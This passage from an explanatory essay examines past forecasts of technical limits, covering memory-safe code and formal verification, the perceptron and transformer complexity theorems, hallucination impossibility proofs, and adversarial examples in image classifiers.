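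More careful C programming was therefore much like the patching that Anderson's panel had criticised. It removed individual errors, but programmers were still using a language in which one mistake could give an attacker control.

### Memory-safe languages and Android

Memory-safe languages take most of this responsibility away from the programmer. In Java and Kotlin, the running program checks every use of a list against the list's length, and an automatic process frees memory only when nothing refers to it. Rust, a newer language for the low-level work usually done in C and C++, also checks lengths as the program runs, but it controls when memory is freed mainly through rules that its compiler enforces. Each piece of data has one owner, and the compiler rejects any program in which a reference could outlast the data it points to. If a programmer forgets the length check in the example above,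 the Rust program stops with an error instead of overwriting the neighbouring memory. An attacker might still be able to crash the program, but that is much less serious than taking control of it.

Google began writing more of Android's new code in these languages and left most of the old code in place. It has since published figures on vulnerabilities in Android. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) and The Hacker News (2025) report some of these figures.

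| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | Fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | No count given | Below 20% |

This fall was specific to memory errors. The counts and shares imply that other kinds of vulnerability rose from about 70 in 2019 to probably more than 100 in 2024. If part of the fall had come from Google changing less of Android's code each year, those other kinds would have fallen too.

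A comparison of the languages supports the same conclusion. Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Google had found one such vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. The Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws. But even if it contained a hundred undiscovered vulnerabilities, its rate would be about one-fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

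The one flaw was a buffer overflow in a library for reading images, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which places blocked-off areas around large pieces of data, would also have stopped anyone from exploiting it. The flaw was possible because Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", which relaxes some of the compiler's rules. Operating systems need such blocks, for instance to control hardware, and they make up about 4% of Android's Rust. If those roughly 200,000 lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities.

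Safer code did not slow Google's programmers down. Vander Stoep reports that changes written in Rust spend about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and that Google rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. This probably matters a great deal for adoption, because a safer design that takes too much time or money may never replace the old one.

Memory safety does not prevent other kinds of flaws, which now account for more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities. A memory-safe program can still give private files to the wrong user or run a user's text as a database command. People often compare the second flaw, called SQL injection, with prompt injection in language models.

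### The seL4 kernel

A memory-safe language rules out one kind of error, whereas a proof can show that a program does everything its designers specified. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware, while everything else runs outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 is close to the small, fully checked component that Anderson's panel had wanted. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C.

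The researchers began with an abstract specification, a precise description of what the kernel should do in response to each request. They then proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. They first defined when a state of the program matches a state in the specification. They then showed that, for every step the C code could take from a matching state, the specification permits a step leading to another matching state. Repeating this argument shows that the code and the specification still match after any number of steps.

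The proof applies whatever other programs do, so it covers malicious users as well as careless ones. As long as its assumptions hold, no program can use a buffer overflow to take over the kernel, crash it or send it into an endless loop. Student projects and work on another version of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before this stage of the proof began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144.

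The seL4 proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including about 9 spent on general tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over 2 person-years. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would need more than 2,600 person-years of proof, which helps explain why developers of large systems did not do the same.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has sharply reduced the effort needed to prove properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, which specialises in such proofs. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and found bugs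 that had gone undetected for years.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source code by feeding it vast numbers of automatically generated inputs. Small test programs pass each input to a library. For each of 239 test programs, Claude proved that the program will finish normally, without crashing or making a memory error, on every input below a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 MB. Testing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

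Nobody could read that much proof, but a program can check it instead. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that a language model's mistakes do little harm here, because a small, well-tested proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann forecast in December 2025 that AI would make this kind of verification mainstream, and proofs on this scale appeared less than a year later.

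The proofs are also about compiled code, so they do not depend on a compiler translating the source correctly. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported a proof about compiled code for x86, a widely used family of processors. The proof covers the complete run of a Linux program, including the standard library code built into it.

Claude's results are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. They cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a simpler and less common design than x86. A library function that no test program calls could still have a buffer overflow. Not crashing is also a weaker guarantee than the seL4 researchers proved, since a decompression program could return the wrong contents every time without crashing.

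### What a proof leaves uncovered

A specification can be wrong or incomplete. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Systems with that label can still have bugs.

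Proofs often leave out part of the system, as they did with CompCert's front end. The original seL4 proof left out 1,200 lines of start-up code and all 600 lines of assembly code. It also assumed that GCC would translate the kernel correctly, although Csmith had found dozens of bugs in GCC. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the kernel's binary code, the instructions the processor runs, behaves as the C code specifies. This removed the need to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what.

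The hardware can differ from the model too. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, exploits a shortcut in most modern processors. When a program checks whether a position lies inside a list, the processor may predict the result and continue before the check finishes. An attacker can supply valid positions repeatedly, so that the processor predicts the next one will also be valid, and then supply one far outside the list. The processor reads a secret from that position and uses it to choose which other piece of memory to load. Once the check finishes, the processor discards the results, but the loaded piece stays in fast temporary storage. The attacker then times reads of different pieces and works out the secret from which one is fast.

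The program's length check is correct in this attack, and so is a proof that the program never returns data from outside the list. But the proof doesn't cover timing or work that the processor starts and then abandons, and neither do Rust's checks. The weakness has lasted because processors that don't guess ahead, which engineers can build, run more slowly.

### Large C programs and software in general

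The forecast that large C programs would keep containing exploitable bugs has held for about half a century. The broader claim that all software must contain them is false, at least for the kinds of bug that a proof can cover. The seL4 kernel, for example, is written in C and has been proved free of memory errors. Large C programs had these errors because checking every memory access took too much work, and easier proofs may now change that. Nobody has proved a complete computer secure, including its hardware and everything its users might want from it, so the record still supports caution about whole systems.

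Anderson's panel distinguished these claims in 1972 by asking why the systems failed, but it badly underestimated how long the alternative would take. Its plan allowed about $8 million and six years for a secure prototype, and the proof of seL4's code came 37 years after the report. For most of that time, people who expected the next operating system to have exploitable flaws would have forecast better than people who expected the panel's design to replace it soon.

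## Limits proved for perceptrons, transformers and language models

An impossibility theorem can support a forecast about systems nobody has built yet, as the 2001 theorem about obfuscators did, but it covers only systems that meet its assumptions. Several times in the history of neural networks, people have taken a correct theorem about one kind of system, or one way of using it, as proof of a limit on a much wider class.

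### Why one threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learns to sort inputs into two classes. Its basic part is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The perceptron learns by adjusting its weights.

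A single threshold unit can't compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

- for inputs 0 and 0, output 0: 0 ≤ *t*
- for inputs 1 and 0, output 1: *w*₁ > *t*
- for inputs 0 and 1, output 1: *w*₂ > *t*
- for inputs 1 and 1, output 0: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no training method or amount of data could make a single threshold unit compute this function.

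### The parity theorem and an unproved judgement

Minsky and Papert (1969) studied a more powerful machine in *Perceptrons*. It computes many yes-or-no features of an image, each based on some of the image's points, and a threshold unit then weighs the features. They wrote that "there is little to say about all perceptrons in general", because a feature that depends on the whole image could compute the answer by itself. Their theorems therefore concern restricted machines, such as those whose features each depend on a limited number of points. A machine's order is the largest number of points that any of its features depends on.

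Their best-known result concerns parity, which is whether the number of black points in an image is odd. Exclusive-or is the two-point case. They proved that a machine computing parity for *n* points must have order *n*, so at least one feature has to depend on every point. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, sets out the proof:

1. Rewrite every feature as a weighted sum of masks. A mask is 1 when all the points in some set are black. This does not raise the order.
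2. Rearranging the points doesn't change parity, so average the machine over all rearrangements. Masks of the same size *i* now have the same weight, *b*ᵢ.
3. An image with *t* black points switches on C(*t*, *i*) masks of size *i*, where C(*t*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* points from *t*. The machine's total is therefore *f*(*t*) = Σ *b*ᵢ C(*t*, *i*), a polynomial in *t* whose degree is at most the order.
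4. As *t* goes from 0 to *n*, the total must switch sides of the threshold at every step. A polynomial that crosses a level *n* times has degree at least *n*.

A related theorem shows that if the machine uses masks and keeps a fixed safety margin between odd and even images, some weight must be at least 2^(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of points in the image. For an image of only 20 by 20 points, that is 2^399.

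Minsky and Papert also estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, with "generally disappointing" results. The machines did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, and making them larger usually didn't help much. Because the theorems helped to explain these failures, they were better grounds for a forecast about machines of this kind than the failures alone.

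In the last chapter, Minsky and Papert turned to perceptrons with several layers. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" but offered no proof. They called explaining or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might find a powerful convergence theorem for such machines. Liu notes that the chapter is mostly interpretation.

Many readers nevertheless took the book as a case against neural networks in general, and research on them declined in the 1970s, though people still dispute how much the book contributed. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark about sterility "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology." That seems harsh, since Minsky and Papert labelled the remark as intuition and asked others to test it. Their 1988 edition is harder to defend, because in it they predicted, when multilayer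 networks were already reviving, that networks trained by gradient descent, the method developers still use today, would fail to scale up.

### Hidden units and backpropagation

In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describe a network that computes exclusive-or with just one extra unit, a hidden unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit adds the two inputs and has a threshold of 1.5. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's value, and has a threshold of 0.5.

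| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The network is consistent with the parity theorem, because its hidden unit depends on both inputs. Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units could solve such problems, but researchers lacked a good way to train them. The perceptron's learning rule compares a unit's output with the correct answer, but the training data contain no correct answer for a hidden unit.

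Backpropagation gets around this by working out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. For each training example, it then takes four steps:

1. Run the network forwards to get every unit's output *o*.
2. Give each output unit an error signal, *δ* = (target − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*).
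3. Work backwards. A hidden unit's error signal is *o*(1 − *o*) times the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds into, each multiplied by the connecting weight.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the error signal of the unit that receives the connection, times the output of the unit that sends it.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the same researchers wrote that their method, unlike earlier ones such as the perceptron's rule, could create useful new features. Designers therefore no longer had to choose the features themselves.

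Backpropagation lacked the kind of guarantee that the perceptron's rule had. It lowers the error a little at a time, so it can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this rarely mattered in their simulations. The theorems about restricted perceptrons are still true, but the forecast about multilayer networks failed because backpropagation worked well in practice without any proof that it would.

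### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer reads a text and produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It passes the text once through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at the same time. Developers can therefore split the work across many processors, which makes it practical to train very large models.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that, because of this design, a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. The circuit's depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input gets, and the number of gates must grow no faster than a fixed power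 of the input's length. Such circuits can do many steps in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups a thousand times. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it through every swap. Most complexity theorists believe that no circuits of fixed depth can solve this problem for every number of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that are probably out of reach, including solving systems of linear equations exactly and some kinds of planning. These limits all depend on unproved conjectures, such as the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

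The result also depends on how precise the numbers inside the transformer are. Earlier theorists assumed unlimited precision and proved that transformers can compute anything a computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal limited precision to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is closer to real models. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) strengthens the case for the limit by considering precision far beyond what is practical.

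The theorem is about exact solutions as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't give a length at which any particular model must fail. In the cup game, a model could combine neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. A model with several dozen layers might therefore, in principle, handle any list of swaps that fits in its prompt, but this doesn't show that training would find such a method.

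### Why writing out the steps removes the limit

A language model can take many passes to answer a question. After producing a token, it adds the token to its input and runs again, so it can write out intermediate steps and read them back. In the cup game, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap. The number of sequential steps therefore grows with the length of the text the model writes.

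Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their theorem does not cover models that read their own earlier output. They later proved that if the number of intermediate steps can grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the conjectures hold, the limit is therefore intrinsic to a single pass, but it does not apply when the same network runs many times.

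They had also speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and that this could be a weakness of building ever larger models. Developers have since given up some of that parallelism by letting models write long chains of reasoning one token at a time. The tradeoff they described still affects cost, because a hard problem can take thousands of sequential passes through the model.

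Some critics don't count step-by-step answers as reasoning. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, the data scientist Federico Nanni calls them "a trick" and says they are still next-token prediction. But for a problem like the cup game, writing out the steps can let a model solve inputs that are probably too long for a single pass. On other problems the steps may help very little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which altering a model's written reasoning had almost no effect on its final answer for many tasks.

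### Multiplication, planning and ARC puzzles

Several failures that researchers once attributed to the architecture have since shrunk or disappeared. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They argued that transformers match patterns from their training data instead of learning a general procedure, and that the models' accuracy would fall quickly as problems got more complex.

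Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the TC⁰ theorem does not explain this failure. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, on multiplication problems with the intermediate steps written out, then gradually removed the steps. The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing the steps, with up to 99% accuracy. So even a small, old transformer could represent the procedure, but ordinary training had failed to find it.

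Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested planning with Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the problems, but fewer than 5% when the researchers replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones, which left the underlying problem unchanged. In September 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. A year later, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program.

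François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can infer a new rule from a few examples of coloured grids. For years, larger models still did poorly on the puzzles, but models trained to reason soon solved them. Chollet and colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

| Task | Earlier score | Later score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication without written steps | GPT-4, four digits (2023): 4% | GPT-2 Small, nine digits (2024): up to 99% | Training that starts with written steps |
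| Blocksworld | GPT-4 (2023): about 35% | o1-preview (2024): 98% | Training to reason at length |
| Disguised Blocksworld | GPT-4 (2023): under 5% | o1-preview (2024): 53% | Training to reason at length |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024): 5% | o3 (December 2024): 76%, or 88% with far more computation | Training to reason, and more computation per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Leading models (early 2025): under 5% | Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026): 85% | Further progress on both |

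Scale alone raised the ARC score only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although the models became far more capable at other things. A forecast that larger models trained in the same way would keep failing was therefore right for four years. A forecast that transformers would keep failing appears to have been wrong, though outsiders can't confirm this because companies don't publish their designs in full. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public ARC puzzles, so part of its gain may have come from that training.

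Tools are another way around a weakness. A model can write a short program and have a computer run it to do the arithmetic. This makes the product people use more accurate without improving the network's own arithmetic. Mohsin and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems to about 72%, compared with 55–65% for reasoning written out in words.

### Failures that have persisted

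Other failures have lasted longer. According to Live Science, a survey of reasoning failures found that models may still change their answer when someone rewords a question, or repeat an answer after a user has told them it is wrong. Peiyang Song, a co-author of the survey, concluded that scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all such failures. The ARC record supports that view. Nanni's conclusion that "we've basically found the limits of transformers" is much broader, and a list of failures can't establish it.

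Even multiplication is still hard for a transformer to learn from questions and answers alone. In 2025 Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues found that a small model trained this way failed almost completely at multiplying two four-digit numbers. When they also trained it to predict the running sum at each digit, it succeeded, so the failure had lasted because of the training method.

Models also still state falsehoods and fail on inputs that attackers choose. Theorists have proved impossibility results about both problems, and the results about attacks depend on their own assumptions.

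### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who independently developed a method similar to backpropagation in 1985, has argued that models that write one token at a time cannot be made reliable. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, with no way back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is correct 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

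The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and permanent. Real models can correct mistakes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 20% chance of returning at each step. As the answer gets longer, the share of steps on course settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%.

Dependence between errors can also make failure more likely. Mohsin and colleagues argue that an early mistake makes later ones more likely, because models learn from text that people wrote but then have to continue from their own errors. They write that a model has no mechanism to detect or correct this drift, but later in the paper they describe methods in which models check and revise their claims. Reinforcement learning on final answers can also encourage a model to correct itself, because after a mistake the model earns the reward only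 if it recovers.

LeCun's curve may still roughly describe how a given model does on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord examined results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and found in 2025 that success fell with task length roughly as it would if the agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. But METR also found that the length of task the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When *e* is small, halving it roughly doubles the length a model can handle at the same success rate. Exponential decay is therefore compatible with rapid progress, and LeCun's formula supports a pessimistic forecast only if there is some further reason to think that *e* will stop falling.

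### The diagonal argument about hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no model can avoid this completely, if any difference between a model's answer and the correct one counts as a hallucination. The proof adapts a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

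List all the models in some class, including every stage of each model's training, and list all possible questions. Then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
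|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer, by definition | no | yes | no |

Every model is wrong about at least one question. Xu and colleagues strengthened this result by choosing an answer to each question that differs from those of all the models listed so far. Each model then gets every question wrong from some point on, so it hallucinates infinitely often.

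The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers based on the models' answers. It shows that every model would get something wrong under some possible set of facts, not that every model is wrong about the actual facts. If the correct answers in some domain follow a computable rule, a program that applies the rule gets them all right. Xu and colleagues argue that their result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but a model needs to be right only about the facts that actually hold. The proof also applies to any computer program that answers questions, so it can't show that language models are worse than other software.

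They also give examples that don't depend on choosing the facts this way. A model that runs in polynomial time can't list every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2^*n* of them. It also can't solve every subset-sum problem unless P = NP. But no other practical system could do these things either, and a model could reply that the task is too large.

A model that fails on infinitely many questions may still rarely fail in practice. Suppose that users ask question *k* with probability 1/2^*k*, and that a model is wrong about every question after the thirtieth. The chance that a user asks one of these infinitely many questions is about one in a billion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this probabilistic view.

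The conclusion also depends on what counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model with outside sources of knowledge. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses a similar proof but counts silence or refusal as failing the task. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. No system could satisfy that request, so refusing would be sensible.

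### The claim of five intrinsic limits

Mohsin and colleagues claim that five weaknesses of language models are intrinsic: hallucination, poor use of long texts, unreliable reasoning, unreliable retrieval of documents, and poor coordination of text with images. Other writers have repeated the claim without its qualifications. In *The Scaling Trap*, guillermopower calls the five "mathematical ceilings" and says the case rests on proof, not opinion. But all four of Mohsin and colleagues' numbered theorems on these weaknesses are about hallucination.

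Two of the four are versions of the diagonal argument. The printed proof of the stronger version contains a mistake. The proof is supposed to return to each model infinitely often by using the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1, but that remainder is always *k*, so each model comes up only once. The proof by Xu and colleagues works, so the result stands.

The third theorem concerns the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. Any model that always answers yes or no will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. The theorem assumes that the model must always answer, but a model could instead decline to answer unless it has a proof.

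According to the fourth theorem, learning *m* arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from other facts, with an error rate of at most *ε*, takes at least on the order of (*m*/*ε*²) log(*m*/*δ*) examples, where *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. This can't be right as stated. If the examples are accurate and each fact is equally likely to appear, *m* ln(*m*/*δ*) examples are enough to see every fact at least once with probability 1 − *δ*, and a model that remembers them all makes no errors. For a million facts and *δ* = 1%, that is about 18 million examples, which is small by the standards of modern training data. The theorem leaves out the real difficulty with rare facts, which is that some of them appear once or never.

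The paper's results on long texts are lemmas, not impossibility theorems, and each depends on a feature that developers can change. One lemma concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences a transformer's next step. To keep the same share of attention among *N* irrelevant tokens, a relevant token needs a score about ln *N* higher than theirs. This margin is about 7 for a thousand irrelevant tokens and 14 for a million, so it only about doubles when their number grows a thousandfold. Another lemma shows that models learn little about distant tokens if these are rare in the training data, which developers can address with longer training texts. The paper includes a long table of fixes.

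The problem is still real, and Mohsin and colleagues cite a finding that a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, trained to handle 128,000 tokens, used only about 64,000 of them effectively. But this is evidence about one model, and the lemmas do not show that later models must have the same problem. The section on reasoning has no impossibility theorem and mostly describes weaknesses of current training and ways to reduce them.

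### Calibration, and permission to say "I don't know"

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a more informative argument in 2023, because it puts a number on the rate of hallucination. They considered a language model that is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements are true. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, they proved that, roughly,

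hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data − miscalibration

with some small terms left out. The reasoning uses a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. If 20% of the birthdays in a large text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to birthdays it has never seen. Since it can't tell which of these are true, and false birthdays greatly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. As Xu and colleagues note, this happens even if the training data contain no errors.

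The bound applies to models that state facts as often as the training text does. In a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a system can avoid hallucination by declining to answer. Their example uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it answers very little. The practical question is how much a model can answer while keeping its errors rare.

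Kalai and colleagues blamed part of the problem on how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They proposed telling the model a confidence level *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

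for answering, which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure.

Mohsin and colleagues make the same criticism of current tests, but the scoring rule they propose doesn't work. A model with confidence *p* in its answer scores 1 − *λ*(1 − *p*) for declining to give it, where *λ* is at most 1. That is never less than *p*, its expected score for answering, so the model would never lose by declining, even when it was nearly certain.

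### How often models hallucinate

In September 2025, OpenAI illustrated the effect of declining to answer with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that models must answer from memory.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers but made about a third as many errors. It would rank lower on a score that counts only correct answers.

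The same trade-off appeared among the leading models of late 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested them on difficult factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but when it failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Error rates are much lower for ordinary questions, especially when the model can search the web. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering a sample of typical ChatGPT requests, 4.8% of its answers contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for o3, released four months earlier. This improvement is compatible with every valid theorem about hallucination, because none limits how rare errors can become on the questions people actually ask.

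## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers reported this weakness in neural networks in 2013 and have tried to remove it since. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini counted more than 9,000 papers published on the subject in about ten years. Attackers broke most of the defences, but the best classifiers are now much harder to fool. Researchers still disagree about what causes the weakness, and their explanations lead to different forecasts for new architectures.

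### How tiny changes add up

Suppose that a classifier *f* gives an image *x* its correct label *y*. An adversarial example is a second image *x′* for which

‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*

Here ‖*x′* − *x*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest size the attacker is allowed. The size can be the largest change to any single number in the image, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. The usual test assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the network and can change each number by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

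Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Like a perceptron's threshold unit, it adds up weighted inputs and chooses a label according to whether the total is positive. An attacker can lower the total by reducing every input with a positive weight by *ε* and raising every input with a negative weight by *ε*. With *n* inputs and weights of average magnitude *m*, the total falls by *εmn*.

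For an image of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, with weights of size 0.1 and *ε* = 0.03, the total falls by 9.2. A total that started at 3, which a standard linear classifier converts to 95% confidence, would end at −6.2, or over 99% confidence in the wrong label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by only 0.17. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and this attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They let each pixel change by a quarter of its range, which is visible but leaves the digits readable.

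An attacker can use backpropagation to calculate how to adjust each pixel to increase a deep network's error, just as developers use it to calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Stronger attacks make many small adjustments of this kind and, after each one, bring the image back within the permitted distance of the original.

### Adversarial training

A natural defence is to train the network on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a min-max problem:

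min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

*θ* stands for the network's weights, *δ* for the attacker's change, and E for the average over training images. *L* is the loss, which is larger the worse the network's answer is. The attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, and the developer looks for weights that keep this damage small. In practice, training repeats three steps:

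1. Start at a random point within *ε* of each training image.
2. Take several steps that increase the loss, staying within *ε* of the original.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting images.

If the second step always found the worst possible change, a low enough loss would guarantee that no permitted attack could work. Nobody can guarantee that it finds the worst change for a large network. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around a few images, it kept reaching similar losses, which suggests that similar attacks would not do much better. Training only on weaker, one-step attacks gave networks no resistance to attacks with several steps when the changes were as large as those in the CIFAR-10 test.

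"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2017) reports that its best CIFAR-10 network, trained on adversarial examples, correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary images and 45.8% of images under the strongest attack tested. With normal training, the same architecture correctly classified 95.2% of ordinary images.

### Why adaptive attacks mattered

Most other defences looked better than adversarial training until researchers tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) applied such attacks to ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

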